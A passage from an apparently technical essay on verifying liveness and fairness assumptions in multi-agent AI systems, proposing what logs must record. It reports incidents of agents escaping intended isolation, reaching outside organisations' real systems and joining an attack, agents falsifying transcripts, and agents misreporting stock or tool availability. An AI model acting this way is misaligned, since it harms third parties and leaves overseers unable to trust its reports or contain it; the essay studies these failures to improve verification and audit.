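Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common goal, so the low share for withheld information is weak evidence about agents with competing interests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers over 2,500 runs in which each agent acts for a different person or organisation and has its own documents, tools and private instructions. The 488 scenarios range from joint legal work to contract negotiations. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

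Of the 20 kinds of failure they describe, three bear directly on liveness:

- **Asking forever.** Some agents kept asking the same peers for information after the peers had said it was unavailable. In teams that gained members over time, this could turn into loops of questions that never led to a finished result.
- **Never asking.** A lead agent reviewing a fee letter reported that a commitment letter was "not available for review". Another agent in the directory had it, but the lead had contacted nobody.
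- **Leaving too early.** Lead agents submitted their work while a peer was still preparing its reply. This became more common as teams grew.

The fee letter case shows that a liveness property can fail even when every counterparty is fair. Nobody had asked the other agent a question, so "answer" was never available to it, and even strong fairness did not require it to act. Any proof that the lead eventually gets the letter must first establish that the lead asks. In these runs, whether the lead asked depended mostly on whether the task description named the documents its peers held.

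Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that withholding information is sometimes correct. A negotiator should keep its owner's lowest acceptable price secret, but a compliance agent that conceals evidence has failed. A verifier therefore has to model withholding as a choice the counterparty may make, rather than treat it as a fault in every case.

According to the study, its results show which failures occur but not how often. AI agents did much of the labeling, and people checked the most important labels. Each model ran only in software designed for it.

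### Channels and parties missing from the model

Two incident reports describe a more basic error, in which the developers' assumptions about the environment were incomplete. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators. Misconfigured evaluations let Claude models reach the real systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

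Neither company had claimed a formal proof that such things couldn't happen. But suppose a verifier had modelled several agents with no channel between them and proved that no agent ever learns another's result. The proof would rely on the invariant that everything an agent knows comes from its own task. If there is even one place where one agent can write and another can read, the invariant fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

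Stronger fairness assumptions can't repair a proof whose model omits a channel or party. A fairness assumption only removes runs from the model, and the runs in these incidents would already have been missing from it. A server that stalls forever violates a fairness assumption but leaves the safety part of the proof intact, whereas a missing channel or party can invalidate both the safety and liveness parts.

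A cautious verifier can include every channel that the developers haven't ruled out. Extra channels don't undermine safety proofs, just as extra options for a language model's output don't. But the verifier can't include a channel or an outside party that nobody has thought of. The developers therefore still need to inspect the real system, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they found bugs at the edges of verified software.

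### What the records leave out

To estimate how often a counterparty neglects an option, a developer needs to know how often it had the option. Cemri and colleagues give success rates for whole tasks but not the number of requests between agents that got an answer, so ten unanswered requests could be out of twelve or out of a million.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it gives the total number of runs reviewed. The company found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate is a poor guide to other systems, because four of the six runs had the same scenario and reached the same organisation. The six runs therefore provide much less evidence than six independent observations would.

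Reporting is also selective. Cemri and colleagues left out closed commercial systems because they couldn't get traces. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) focuses on similarly unnoticed failures in an agent system in regular use. They caused no visible task failure and set off no alarm, and people discovered them hours to months later. If a counterparty neglected a request that nobody was following up, that would be just as easy to miss.

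The surviving records can be incomplete or wrong. METR's data on the Hugging Face incident lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Even when a transcript is complete and accurate, the cause of a failure can be unclear. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, failed runs often finish without an error signal, and language models that judge the same run may disagree about what went wrong.

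The largest gap in these logs, as evidence about a fairness assumption, is that they don't show what would have happened after they ended. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent waited four times, then submitted its memorandum without the assessment it had requested from a technical specialist. From the lead's side, the specialist appears never to have answered, but the specialist's log shows that it finished the assessment and tried to send it after the exchange had closed.

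In most cases there is no second log to check against. If a request to a supplier is still open when the run ends after a minute, the supplier has missed a 30-second deadline, but the log can't show whether it would ever have answered.

Repeating the run can help a little. Jha and colleagues ran their agents on each outage several times. Gemini 3 Flash found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of the scenarios, but in every run for only 51%. One failure therefore doesn't show that an agent always fails in the same situation.

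### What a log must contain to check a bound

To check a fixed bound of the kind described in the second section, a developer needs a record of availability. Suppose that a supplier's agent can accept an order while the order is open and its stock system is running. The log has ten positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order open | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
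| Stock system running | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Order accepted | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

"Accept" was never available for more than two positions in a row without happening, so the supplier met a weak bound of 2. The supplier accepted at its seventh opportunity, so it broke a strong bound of 6 and met a strong bound of 7. The buyer's log has only the first and last rows. A buyer who treated "order open" as "accept available" would count nine positions without an acceptance and wrongly accuse the supplier of breaking the weak bound.

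A log that supports this calculation needs the following entries:

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| The name of each option, as in the proof | The verdict depends on which steps count as the same option |
| When the option became available and when it stopped being available | Otherwise inability looks like neglect |
| When an agent took the option, which agent it was and for whom it acted | Another agent's action may not satisfy the assumption |
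| Which agents could reach each other at the time | A request that could not arrive puts no obligation on anyone |
| How each wait ended: action, withdrawal, timeout or end of the run | An interrupted wait is neither an answer nor a refusal |
| The same data for successful runs | Without them there is no rate |

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that methods for diagnosing multi-agent failures mostly use execution traces but omit the pattern of connections between agents.

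The entries also need a common sequence. If two machines' clocks differ slightly, their logs can conflict about whether the stock system stopped before or after the order arrived, and this can change the count. Giving every message an identifier helps because it matches the message's sending to its receipt, and the sending must come first. Where no message links two events, the log should include the possible clock error, and the checker should report a violation only if every sequence consistent with that error violates the bound.

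Availability is the hardest entry to get right, because an agent's statement isn't reliable evidence of it. In one scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent insisted that only two were available, although its warehouse had 40, and the shopper gave up. Someone reading only the messages might conclude that the merchant could not accept the order, but the warehouse records show that it could have accepted it throughout the conversation.

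The error can be accidental. After its built-in browsing tool failed twice, another agent in their experiments told its colleagues that it had no working web access. It had access through a different tool, which it never tried. A log based on its messages would have wrongly recorded web access as unavailable.

The availability entries should therefore come from the systems that determine what an agent can do, such as the warehouse database or the network settings, and agents should be unable to change the entries. A company that runs all the agents can arrange this itself. When the agents belong to different companies, sharing these entries could reveal a merchant's stock levels or a buyer's budget to the other side. An auditor that both companies trust could compare the two logs and disclose only whether the agents met the bound, but the companies would have to agree to this before the agents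 start trading.
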